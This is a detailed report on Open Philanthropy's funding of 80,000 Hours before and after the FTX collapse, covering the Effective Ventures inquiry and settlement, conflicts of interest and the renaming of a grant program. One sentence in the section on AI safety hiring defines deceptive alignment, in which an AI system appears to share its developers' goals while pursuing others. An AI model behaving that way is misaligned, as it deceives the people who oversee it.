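# Open Philanthropy's funding of 80,000 Hours after the FTX collapse, 2023–2024

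## The funder, the career-advice group and its parent charity before November 2022

Open Philanthropy was a large American grantmaker, and from 2017 it was the biggest donor to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. Both are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways to do good. The later grants came from Open Philanthropy's budget for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

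Most of the money Open Philanthropy distributed came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Good Ventures employs no full-time staff and relies on the recommendations of Open Philanthropy and of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its announcement of the new name, *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It had distributed $500 million in 2022 by August of that year, according to a Fast Company figure cited in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022).

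80,000 Hours started in 2011. It runs a website, a podcast and a job board, and offers one-on-one calls. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) counted the equivalent of 25 full-time staff at the end of 2022, up from 14 two years earlier. Podcast listening had doubled since 2020, and the number of calls had tripled.

*80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2023) described 80,000 Hours as a project of two charities, Effective Ventures Foundation UK (EV UK) and Effective Ventures US (EV US). It set up its own legal entities only when it left them (80,000 Hours, 2025). The two charities, together known as Effective Ventures, acted as the legal entity for several projects and gave them office support. These projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy (Idealist, *Effective Ventures*).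 EV UK had been a registered charity since November 2012, and its stated purposes include educating people about "the ethics of career choices".

The parent charity used to be called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), according to the copy of a grant entry in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support*. One of the charity's projects kept that name, so a 2017 document that mentions CEA may mean either the project or the whole charity.

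### How a grant reached a project with no legal existence

For each grant, an investigator, often the program officer for the field, worked out a proposal with the potential recipient. According to Open Philanthropy, this stage took one to three months, but it could take a week or less if staff knew the organisation well. If the investigator thought the case was strong, they wrote it up for senior leadership, which usually decided within a week or two whether to give "conditional approval". The grants team then gathered the practical details and sent a formal recommendation to an outside funding partner.

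Open Philanthropy's authority ended with its recommendation. The partner ran legal checks and could refuse, but it hardly ever did. Of more than 3,500 formal recommendations, over 99.5 per cent led to a grant, and most of the rest were cancelled at the recipient's request. This account of the process includes payment times for 2023, so the details may have differed in 2017.

The partner varied. According to an older Open Philanthropy FAQ for applicants, grants usually came through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (an account at a public charity, from which a donor recommends grants), and Good Ventures was one of several alternatives. Good Ventures lists the 2017 to 2020 grants to 80,000 Hours in its database, but this does not fully establish which account paid each one, because its database and Open Philanthropy's generally overlap. Tuna and Moskovitz were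 the main funders in either case.

Open Philanthropy's grant entries name only 80,000 Hours as the recipient. Since 80,000 Hours could not have its own bank account, one of the Effective Ventures charities must have taken the money on its behalf. This inference fits the record of a grant from a separate funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $120,000 for 80,000 Hours in January 2020. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of 80,000 Hours* names the charity that received that grant as Centre for Effective Altruism USA. The arrangement mattered later because the parent charity's trustees were legally answerable for the money, whoever ran 80,000 Hours from day to day.

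### The grants from 2017 to 2022

Open Philanthropy recommended six grants to 80,000 Hours before FTX failed. Five were for general support, so 80,000 Hours could spend them on its ordinary work.

| Award date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | General support | $1,125,000 |
| February 2018 | General support | $510,000 |
| February 2019 | General support over two years | $4,795,803 |
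| February 2020 | General support | $3,457,284 |
| May 2022 | General support | $1,250,000 |
| June 2022 | Marketing | $3,000,000 |
| **Total** | | **$14,138,087** |

These amounts come from Open Philanthropy's grants list, where all six grants appear under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, a name the program adopted only in 2023.

Open Philanthropy gave by far its fullest explanation for the first grant. The money was to pay for four junior hires, a salary rise of about 30 per cent and some advertising. Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant mainly by 80,000 Hours' record of getting people to change their career plans. 80,000 Hours measured this in "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". It designed each unit to be worth about as much as one Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give part of one's income to effective charities. It scored bigger changes as 10 and smaller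 ones as 0.1. By the end of November 2016 it had counted about 1,500 units since its founding, some 900 of them in 2016 alone, at a historical average cost of £472 each.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, questioned these figures but was fairly confident that at least half of the units were "meaningful and valuable". If the other half were worth nothing, a good unit would have cost at most £944, which still looks cheap for a lifetime's change of career. The count itself was also open to doubt, because some people would have made similar changes at about the same time anyway, under the influence of others in the movement. Open Philanthropy found some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought they gave the group too much credit. Many of the most striking successes seemed to come from personal networking that would be hard to scale up. Open Philanthropy still recommended the grant,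 but held back about $375,000 of second-year marketing money until the first year's results came in.

The value Open Philanthropy placed on plan changes rested on a more general assumption about people. In the same month, it made a related grant of $2.5 million to CEA. Its write-up of that grant, *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017), sets out Beckstead's assumption that when thoughtful, well-meaning people change their choices after hearing reasonable arguments, the result is likely to be good in expectation. Beckstead presented this as a prior belief rather than a finding. Anyone who rejects it has much less reason to value plan changes, however carefully 80,000 Hours counted them.

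Beckstead, who investigated Open Philanthropy's grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, was also one of the Centre's trustees. The Centre disclosed this publicly in *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), and Open Philanthropy conducts its investigations under a conflict-of-interest policy. Still, a small group of people gave, received and supervised this money, and Beckstead was again part of it in 2022, as head of the FTX Foundation.

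#### Setting the amount

In 2017 Open Philanthropy had announced in advance how it would size the next grant. It would recommend the smallest of three sums, or

grant = min($1.25 million, *D*, $3.75 million − *B*),

where *D* is what 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017 and *B* is its bank balance. The fixed sum capped the grant. The term with *B* kept Open Philanthropy from filling reserves beyond $3.75 million, and *D* tied its generosity to everyone else's. Open Philanthropy expected the rule to produce between $750,000 and $1.25 million.

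It produced $510,000. Open Philanthropy confirmed on the page for the 2018 grant that the donations from others were the smallest of the three. 80,000 Hours had therefore evidently raised $510,000 elsewhere in 2017, about half of the roughly $1 million it had raised in the year to February 2017. A large new donor can lead smaller ones to hold back, and Open Philanthropy expected some of that at CEA, but no source attributes the drop at 80,000 Hours to this.

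The rule limited dependence on Open Philanthropy less than it appears to. It capped the new grant at what other donors had given the year before, but it did not apply to the $1,125,000 that Open Philanthropy had already awarded in 2017, about 69 per cent of that year's combined total. Open Philanthropy went further for CEA, saying it planned to keep its funding below half of the total budget, but it published no such ceiling for 80,000 Hours.

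Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* records the next grant as $4,795,803 over two years, or about $2.4 million a year, nearly five times the 2018 figure. It does not mention matching other donors.

By 2020 a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers was setting the amount. Members read material from several large effective altruism grantees, discussed it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among them, with the option of saving some for later. Each organisation received the average of the members' proposals. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the funder tried this because its staff found it hard to judge the right size of grant as these organisations grew, and harder still to provide enough oversight "given how much of their funding we’re providing". It also warned that other donors sometimes thought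 its investigations were more thorough than they were. Averaging makes a grant less dependent on one person's taste but doesn't add knowledge that all the members lack. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022.

Open Philanthropy lists the 2020 grant as $3,457,284, while Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* gives $2,893,125 for what is plainly the same grant. Neither source explains the $564,159 difference. One possible cause is a plan to share some grants with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after legal charges against Delo, and its main funders paid the full cost of the affected grants, but it did not say which ones they were. With the lower figure, the total for 2017 to 2022 would be $13,573,928.

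#### A larger program and shorter explanations

The stated purpose had shifted somewhat by 2020. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote of helping talented young people find careers with social impact. In 2020 it described 80,000 Hours as trying to fix skill shortages in careers that address "the world’s most pressing problems", though it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

Claire Zabel, who took over this area of grantmaking from Beckstead in early 2019, made the longtermist case most directly in a 2022 update. In Zabel's experience, projects meant to protect the long-run future were short of suitable people, while there was plenty of money to give. Zabel therefore thought it made sense to fund work that brought in more people, such as the full-time advisers at 80,000 Hours. The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and had already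 passed $65 million for 2022 when Zabel wrote. If the team counted the whole 2019 grant to 80,000 Hours in that year's figure, the grant made up more than a quarter of the 2019 total. The two grants to 80,000 Hours in 2022 together come to less than 7 per cent of $65 million.

No grant appears for 2021. In 2022 the funding shifted towards marketing, for which Open Philanthropy gave $3 million (*80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)*), against $1.25 million for everything else. Web use had fallen by 20 per cent in 2021, and it grew by 38 per cent in 2022 after 80,000 Hours put more into marketing. Open Philanthropy published only a few sentences of reasoning for both grants. Zabel's update suggests this was because the team had come to think that most of what it wanted to fund would meet its standard for funding anyway, and that it would learn far less from a fifth evaluation of the same grantee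 than from the first.

### FTX money in Effective Ventures

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism. It funded a non-profit, the FTX Foundation, which created the FTX Future Fund to make grants. The operation was new, and in May 2022 Beckstead, by then the foundation's chief executive, told the Associated Press that about five people worked there (Fortune, 2022). William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, advised the Future Fund. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Charity Commission's report on EV UK, describes one of the charity's trustees as the foundation's chief executive and another as an adviser to the Future Fund.

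The Future Fund's grants included $13.9 million for CEA and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2022). Effective Ventures listed both organizations among its projects. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that Effective Ventures received $26.8 million in donations. That is less than the two grants combined, perhaps because the fund had not paid everything it had announced. The Charity Commission (2024) gives a figure of just over £3 million, but its inquiry concerned only the UK charity, so most of the rest presumably went to EV US.

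Effective Ventures UK's income rose from £18.64 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.57 million a year later, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*. The later figure appears to include the US charity. At about $1.27 to the pound, the $26.8 million was about £21 million, which is 15 per cent of the later year's income and less than a fifth of the increase. These shares are rough because the periods do not match exactly. Open Philanthropy was the group's primary funder that year.

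The regulator nonetheless counted FTX among EV UK's major funders. When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the charity still held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. Two months later Effective Ventures (2023) stated that the UK charity was "not reliant on the FTX-related funds for its future operations". The trustees had an obvious interest in saying so while under inquiry, but the sums support their statement, which does not cover EV US.

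80,000 Hours had taken little money directly from Bankman-Fried. Its *Our donors* lists between £100,000 and £400,000 from him before 2017, and between £50,000 and £100,000 from his trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2018 and 2019. The FTX Foundation is not among the listed donors of more than £25,000. 80,000 Hours was tied to Bankman-Fried more closely by reputation, because it had held him up as a good example of a career path it rated highly. It was also not a separate legal entity from Effective Ventures, so any claim on the parent charities over FTX money was a risk for 80,000 Hours too.

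## Effective Ventures under inquiry, settlement and break-up, 2022–2025

On 16 November 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, EV UK appointed its first chief executive, Howie Lempel, a former head of 80,000 Hours. The date appears in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022). Until then the leaders of 80,000 Hours and the other projects had reported directly to the charities' boards. Cotton-Barratt and rebecca (2023), in *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, announced his appointment and that of Zachary Robinson at EV US, both temporary, on 30 January 2023. Rebecca Kagan, a member of the EV US board, said the interim chief executives would handle matters affecting a whole charity, including the legal response, while project leaders stayed in charge of their projects.

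### The Charity Commission's inquiry

On 19 November 2022 EV UK sent a serious incident report to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Charities use these reports to disclose events that cause or threaten significant harm or loss. The report covered FTX's bankruptcy, the FTX money EV UK held and the links between FTX and two EV UK trustees. The Commission asked for more detail, and on 2 December the trustees replied that they had excluded colleagues with actual or perceived conflicts of interest from all decisions about the bankruptcy.

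The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December and announced it on 30 January 2023. It set out to examine whether the charity's assets were at risk, and how the trustees managed the charity and its relationships with funders. It used its legal powers several times to obtain documents from the trustees and others. In February 2023 the trustees filed a second report, about a past safeguarding incident involving a former trustee. Their investigation found no wider safeguarding problem in the charity, and the Commission advised them to tighten their procedures further.

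In its report of 22 May 2024, the Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed. They had set aside the FTX money and not spent it. They had also obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. Someone who suspects that property comes from crime can request this defence before dealing with it, to avoid committing an offence.

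The Commission was more critical of how the charity had worked before the collapse. EV UK had given trustees and staff no formal training in recognising or handling conflicts of interest. Until October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy, it had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts. It had financial policies but did not always follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But it complained in a press release that it was not always clear whether two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. Both resigned during the inquiry. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) dates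 Beckstead's resignation to 23 August 2023 and MacAskill's to 21 September.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing" and described the stronger controls it had since introduced. It quoted the Commission's conclusion that the trustees "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", but left out the first half of the sentence, in which the Commission identifies "these things" as weaknesses in the charity and its governance.

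Effective Ventures had meanwhile commissioned its own investigation from the law firm Mintz, which finished in September 2023. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known of Bankman-Fried's fraud. Effective Ventures published this result but no further details, because it did not want to expose people who had spoken in confidence or to waive legal privilege. Outsiders therefore can't check how Mintz reached its conclusion. The result also doesn't establish whether anyone missed warning signs, and Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern.

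### The settlement with FTX

To pay creditors, the managers of a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money that the company gave away before it failed. EV UK settled with the FTX estate in November 2023. In the same month, FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement of more than $22.5 million with EV US (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*).

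The two charities paid $26,786,503 between them. Effective Ventures said this equalled everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK paid $4,246,503, and EV US paid the remaining $22,540,000. Habryka wondered on the Effective Altruism Forum why the Commission's report gave only the smaller sum. The report left out EV US, so the two figures do not conflict.

EV US had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, according to a forum commenter who had read the court filing. The estate gave up its claim to that money in return for all of the 2022 money. The commenter thought EV US had a much better defence for the 2018 payments, because they were made more than four years before FTX went bankrupt and it would have been harder to prove that Bankman-Fried's trading firm was already insolvent at the time. The commenter also said that most of the money from FTX was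 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, with smaller sums for the Atlas Fellowship, the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can.

#### Whose money paid for it

Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the EV US settlement. Effective Ventures replied that it had already secured the funding and would not use new donations or, apart from FTX's own money, anything that donors had given to a specific project. It later added, without naming a donor, that all the money had either come from FTX or gone towards the settlement with the original donor's knowledge and support.

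Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) shows that the charity paid its share of the settlement, £3,340,021, out of the ring-fenced FTX money. It had set aside £3,580,291, so it needed no help from Open Philanthropy or anyone else to pay the estate.

For EV US, Habryka's claim remains a guess. Effective Ventures' statement suggests that at least one donor other than FTX agreed to let its money be used for the settlement. Open Philanthropy was the group's largest funder, which makes it an obvious candidate but is not evidence that it paid. The parts of the court filing that forum users summarised give what EV US had received and would return, but not the source of the repayment.

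According to the UK accounts, EV UK owed Open Philanthropy £3,352,129 in grants to be returned at the end of June 2023. This was almost certainly unused money for a shared office in London, since it exactly matches the amount recorded for that office. EV UK's payment to the FTX estate was only about £12,000 less, but the two sums are almost certainly unrelated.

FTX's collapse cost EV UK some money of its own. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for young people, had spent money through EV UK while EV US held its FTX funding. When EV US ring-fenced what was left, EV UK had to cover a deficit of £1,403,659 from its unrestricted funds. It covered another £137,524 for Project Solve, which closed after losing FTX, its only funder. The accounts don't identify the donors whose money covered these amounts.

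### Open Philanthropy's grants to the parent charity

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Effective Ventures Foundation in December 2022, the month the inquiry opened, totalling $11,425,000 after an update in March 2023. Longterm Wiki's copy of the funder's entry lists their purpose as general support and places them within Open Philanthropy's work on the community concerned with global catastrophic risks. It mentions neither FTX nor legal fees. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,750,000 for EV US in February 2023.

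General support can pay for legal fees, and EV UK's spending on professional fees rose from about £168,000 in the year to June 2022 to £1.94 million the following year. The accounts do not separate legal fees from other professional fees or match them to a donor, so it would be wrong to describe these grants as a legal fund. The grants total at most $14,175,000, less than two thirds of the EV US settlement, so they could not have paid for all of it on their own.

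Open Philanthropy kept sending money through Effective Ventures to its projects during the inquiry. Six months after the inquiry opened, Open Philanthropy recommended $11 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, June 2023)* (2023).

EV UK depended far more on Open Philanthropy than it ever had on FTX. The table draws on the charity's accounts, the latest being Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), and excludes EV US.

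| Year to June | EV UK's total income | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy's share | Donations from the FTX Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £55.7 million | £38.3 million | 69% | £1.5 million |
| 2023 | £62.0 million | £39.0 million | 63% | £2.8 million |
| 2024 | £31.7 million | £14.4 million | 45% | None recorded |
| 2025 | £12.1 million | £7.1 million | 59% | None recorded |

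Over the first two years, Open Philanthropy gave EV UK about 18 times as much as the FTX Foundation did. Open Philanthropy's grants hardly changed in the year FTX failed, though a single large grant can distort a comparison of two years. They fell later, as projects began to leave the charity. In the 2024 accounts, the trustees still said EV UK depended on Open Philanthropy for a majority of its funding, although the grants they disclosed were slightly less than half of that year's income.

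FTX's donations over the two years totalled about £4.2 million, roughly £900,000 more than EV UK repaid. Part of that money may have arrived in the second half of 2021, before the period for which Effective Ventures repaid everything.

### People on both sides of the grants

Several people moved between Open Philanthropy and the organisations it funded. Zach Robinson was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff until early 2023, then interim chief executive of EV US, and for five months of that year also company secretary of EV UK. The boards of the two charities then chose Robinson to lead the Centre for Effective Altruism, as they announced in *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*. The three-member search committee, which included Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, considered hundreds of candidates, partly through anonymised work tests.

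Lempel led Open Philanthropy's first work on global catastrophic risks in 2014, then ran 80,000 Hours and later EV UK, both major grantees. Open Philanthropy's chief executive hired Lempel back in the autumn of 2023. Lempel left EV UK on 7 December, so may well have agreed to join the charity's largest funder while still running the charity. In *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK*, Lempel explained that the interim post at EV UK had always been temporary and that the charity still needed a full-time chief executive. Open Philanthropy announced in February 2024 that Lempel had returned at the start of the year and was interim managing director for global catastrophic risks, the part of the organisation that funded 80,000 Hours. The announcement does not mention any rules for the period between Lempel's hiring and departure from EV UK.

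Both before and after a change of leader in February 2024, the head of the Open Philanthropy team that funded 80,000 Hours was also a trustee of EV UK, the charity responsible for it. Zabel had been a trustee since 2019 and had led the team for most of that time. In February 2024, Eli Rose, another member of the team, became its interim leader and moved from the EV US board to the EV UK board. Zabel resigned as a trustee in March. According to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, Zabel had wanted to leave the board about a year earlier but stayed to guide the charity through the crisis.

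Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) acknowledged in its accounts that Zabel and Rose had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about the charity's projects. Under the conflict-of-interest rules described in the accounts, the legal team keeps a register, every board meeting opens with a request for disclosures, and new trustees sign a declaration of interests.

These rules govern disclosure and don't set out who must stay out of which decision. The accounts record that another trustee, Patrick Gruban, took no part in decisions about EV UK's grants to Effective Altruism Germany, which Gruban helped to run. They contain no such statement about Zabel or Rose, though either may still have stepped aside, at EV UK or under Open Philanthropy's own conflict-of-interest policy.

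The Commission had criticised EV UK for a similar uncertainty over the two trustees linked to FTX. The inquiry's remit covered the trustees' relationships with funders in general, but its published findings on conflicts discuss only FTX and do not mention Open Philanthropy. A funder's employee on the board can bring useful knowledge and closely monitor how the money is used. The interests of funder and charity usually align, but they can differ, for example over whether the charity must return an unused grant, and when they do, a trustee must act only for the charity.

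### The break-up of Effective Ventures

The group began to break up within a month of FTX's bankruptcy. EV UK controlled EV US as its sole member until 7 December 2022, when the two charities became independent of each other. They continued to work together.

Because of the separation, it mattered more which charity held a project's money. During the year to June 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism transferred £2,025,000 held by EV UK to 80,000 Hours, and 80,000 Hours transferred an equal sum held by EV US to the Centre. The donor agreed to the exchange. It left each project's total funds unchanged but allowed 80,000 Hours to keep its UK operations going for longer.

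In May 2023, 80,000 Hours looked into leaving Effective Ventures, and the group's leaders approved the plan. 80,000 Hours gave its reasons that December in *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*. It wanted a governing structure suited to its purpose, operations designed around its own staff, and less dependence on other organisations, which brought "financial, legal, and reputational risks". The last reason fits the FTX crisis closely, but 80,000 Hours did not mention FTX. It had considered leaving at various points over the previous three years, so the idea was probably older than the crisis.

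In November 2023, Effective Ventures' UK trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation. When it announced the plan, Effective Ventures said the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation much more obvious. Another reason it gave, unrelated to FTX, was that many of the projects were now well established and would benefit from structures designed for their own needs.

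The trustees expected the work to take one to two years. Longview Philanthropy left EV UK on 1 February 2024, and four other projects followed before 80,000 Hours completed its own exit on 31 March 2025. 80,000 Hours announced the result in May. It had created two British entities with separate boards:

- 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit company, runs the website, podcast, job board and one-on-one advice.
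- 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property.

80,000 Hours no longer shares a legal entity with the other projects, so a claim against one of them should not reach its money the way the FTX claims might have. Personal ties to Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures remained. 80,000 Hours disclosed that the new company's five directors included Alex Lawsen, a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy who had previously managed 80,000 Hours' advising team. All three trustees of the foundation worked for Effective Ventures or for one of its current or former projects, and none worked for Open Philanthropy.

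EV UK does not plan to take on new projects and expects to close in 2026 or later. In November 2025 it sold Wytham Abbey, a conference venue it had bought in April 2022, for £6 million. It had already written £8.6 million off the building's value. EV UK still held £994,653 in the fund for 80,000 Hours when its financial year ended in June 2025, three months after 80,000 Hours left.

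## The change from effective altruism community growth to catastrophic-risk capacity building

In August or September 2023, while Effective Ventures was still under inquiry, the Open Philanthropy team that funded 80,000 Hours changed its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could seriously harm people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system pursuing goals its makers never intended.

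The team's old name varied. In March 2022 its head, Claire Zabel, called it the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team, and a colleague at Open Philanthropy wrote of "Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth". Open Philanthropy's newsletter of 25 May 2023 still listed grants under "Effective Altruism Community Growth" (Open Philanthropy, 2023). This is limited evidence that the team still used that name, because one of the two grants under the heading went to One for the World. Two weeks earlier, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2023), had placed that group under a sister program for effective altruism work on global health and wellbeing.

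*EA Funds organisational update*, a forum post of 2 August (calebp, 2023), gave Zabel's title as head of EA Community Growth (Longtermism). Zabel, who wrote part of the post, still referred to a longtermism portfolio. On 26 September Open Philanthropy advertised new roles on its Global Catastrophic Risks team, and the hiring notice mentioned the capacity-building team's old name only in a footnote.

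Open Philanthropy then retroactively applied the new name on its website to its old grants to 80,000 Hours and to a September 2020 Washington Post article. It also applied the name to its February 2022 post announcing the sister program, whose subject is not catastrophic risk. The label on an old grant therefore does not show why Open Philanthropy made it.

### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave

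In October 2023, during Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session for job applicants, someone asked about the change of name to Global Catastrophic Risks. Staff answered that nobody needs a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI or biology. They had chosen the name from a few contenders after a survey. They said it marked no "sharp break" in how they had been operating, and they did not think it implied any specific change of strategy. They added that it was the original name for that part of the organisation, and that Open Philanthropy had used it in posts from 2015 and 2018.

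In March 2024 Open Philanthropy added a second reason, that risks from AI and biology could threaten many lives in the near future. This complements the first reason, because even someone who cares only about people alive today has cause to work on a danger that may arrive while those people are alive.

But both reasons concern the word "Longtermism", and the October question was about the whole division, which had also used that name. Neither explains why the team also dropped "Effective Altruism". It could have called itself Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Catastrophic Risks), and the sister program kept a name in that form.

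The claim of continuity is better supported, since the hiring notice was consistent with longtermism. In it, Open Philanthropy said the team was concerned with problems that could destroy or drastically worsen "the future of sentient life", and it wanted applicants who shared its goals on existential risk.

### Was it about FTX?

Open Philanthropy may have wanted some distance from effective altruism when it adopted the new name, about ten months after FTX failed. The most direct support comes from *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), in which Berger hoped to keep the benefits of funding effective altruism "while having a little more independence from a community and brand" that Open Philanthropy could not control. Berger also regretted not objecting to the grant for Wytham Abbey, which had become a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt the reputation of people who had nothing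 to do with it. But Berger wrote this six months after the renaming and presented the relationship with effective altruism as something to think about during 2024, so it makes the motive plausible but does not show that it influenced the renaming in 2023.

The August 2023 post is closer in time and concerns the separation of EA Funds, a grantmaking project within Effective Ventures, from Open Philanthropy. calebp, who ran EA Funds, traced the wish for more independence to the shutdown of the FTX Future Fund. The chairs of two of its funds also worked on Zabel's team and were to step down as chairs, and Zabel would no longer meet calebp to give advice. One expected benefit was a lower risk that either organisation's actions would damage the other. Most of the other benefits concerned the dependence of applicants, and of EA Funds itself, on a single large funder. To support the separation,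 Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. It probably would not have done so if it had mainly wanted to end an embarrassing association.

The sister program's name fits less well with the suspicion that Open Philanthropy was trying to remove the words "Effective Altruism" from its public branding in 2023. That program, one of Open Philanthropy's two for the movement, still had the words in its name in March 2024 and March 2025. It dropped them later in 2025.

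The team's interest in AI also predated its new name. Eight months before FTX failed, Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, proposed spending much more on drawing people into AI safety through courses and university groups. Zabel also wanted to fund marketing for existing writing and videos, reasoning that few people have the deep understanding needed to make good new material, while spreading material mostly takes money and marketing skill. Zabel also proposed bringing effective altruism to more people outside the English-speaking West, so in 2022 the team saw no need to choose between AI safety and the wider movement.

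FTX's collapse changed Open Philanthropy's budget plans. Berger explained that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give away tens of billions of dollars. Without it, expected future funding for work on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the value of spending in a field rises with the logarithm of the total. If the total is *F*, the value is *k* ln *F* for some constant *k*, and one more dollar adds about *k*/*F*. Halving *F* therefore doubles what the next dollar achieves.

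Two other events influenced the decision. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022 and later recovered half of the loss. The decline affected its global health budget more because more of those grants were close to the funding cut-off. Rapid progress in AI also led Berger to expect larger effects from the technology. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough grants. It had raised its standard for these grants after FTX failed, to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some earlier spending, and kept the higher standard.

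FTX also affected the capacity-building team's daily work, since the team led the search for applicants who had lost Future Fund money. Any link between FTX and the team's change of name is a guess. The guess is reasonable for the removal of "Effective Altruism" but poor for the removal of "Longtermism", for which Open Philanthropy gave reasons that fit its older name and its views on AI.

### Paying for people rather than research

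Open Philanthropy's AI and biosecurity teams fund work meant to reduce catastrophic risks directly. The capacity-building team shares their aims, but tries to get such work the people and attention it needs. For example, it might fund a course that teaches engineers to run AI safety experiments, rather than the experiments themselves.

Open Philanthropy argued in the hiring notice, as Zabel had in 2022, that suitable people were scarce. It wanted to subsidise the growth of young fields, and it singled out AI safety because transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) might arrive within "a small number of years or decades". The case for a subsidy is strongest if transformative AI is only a few years away, because over several decades universities and ordinary careers might produce enough specialists without much help.

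Open Philanthropy advertised five kinds of post on the team, including one in AI Safety Capacity-Building. Grant applications in this area were numerous and growing, and the AI teams had mostly not handled them. The new recruit would assess research mentorship programs, grants to individuals changing career, and courses for mid-career people from other fields. Open Philanthropy wanted someone with enough technical knowledge to discuss topics such as deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Past grants of this type had supported ARENA, a program that trains people in machine-learning engineering, and an online course by BlueDot Impact. Another post was for university groups, partly because groups devoted to AI alignment had shown strong early results.

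Research and recruitment overlap. Open Philanthropy counted an expert survey on AI progress among the grants that would fall to the AI capacity-building role, although most people would call a survey research. Its AI governance team was also open to hiring someone to work on its own talent pipelines. Claire Zabel had argued in 2022 that good research can attract people as effectively as projects designed to recruit them, because one new idea may raise several questions for others to work on.

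### Size, scope and leadership

In 2022, still under its old name, the team directed over $100 million across hundreds of grants, more than double the year before. Zabel had put the 2021 figure at about $60 million, so if the two counts are comparable, the 2022 total was above $120 million. That was roughly a sixth of everything Open Philanthropy recommended that year. By 2025, Open Philanthropy said the program had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million, an average of about $350,000 each. They ranged from support for one person's career change to $11 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

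The program kept its older grantees after the name change. In the hiring notice, Open Philanthropy named 80,000 Hours, CEA and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, as examples of its larger grants. It also mentioned courses in biosecurity, and in 2025 it still described biosecurity and AI as the program's special focus.

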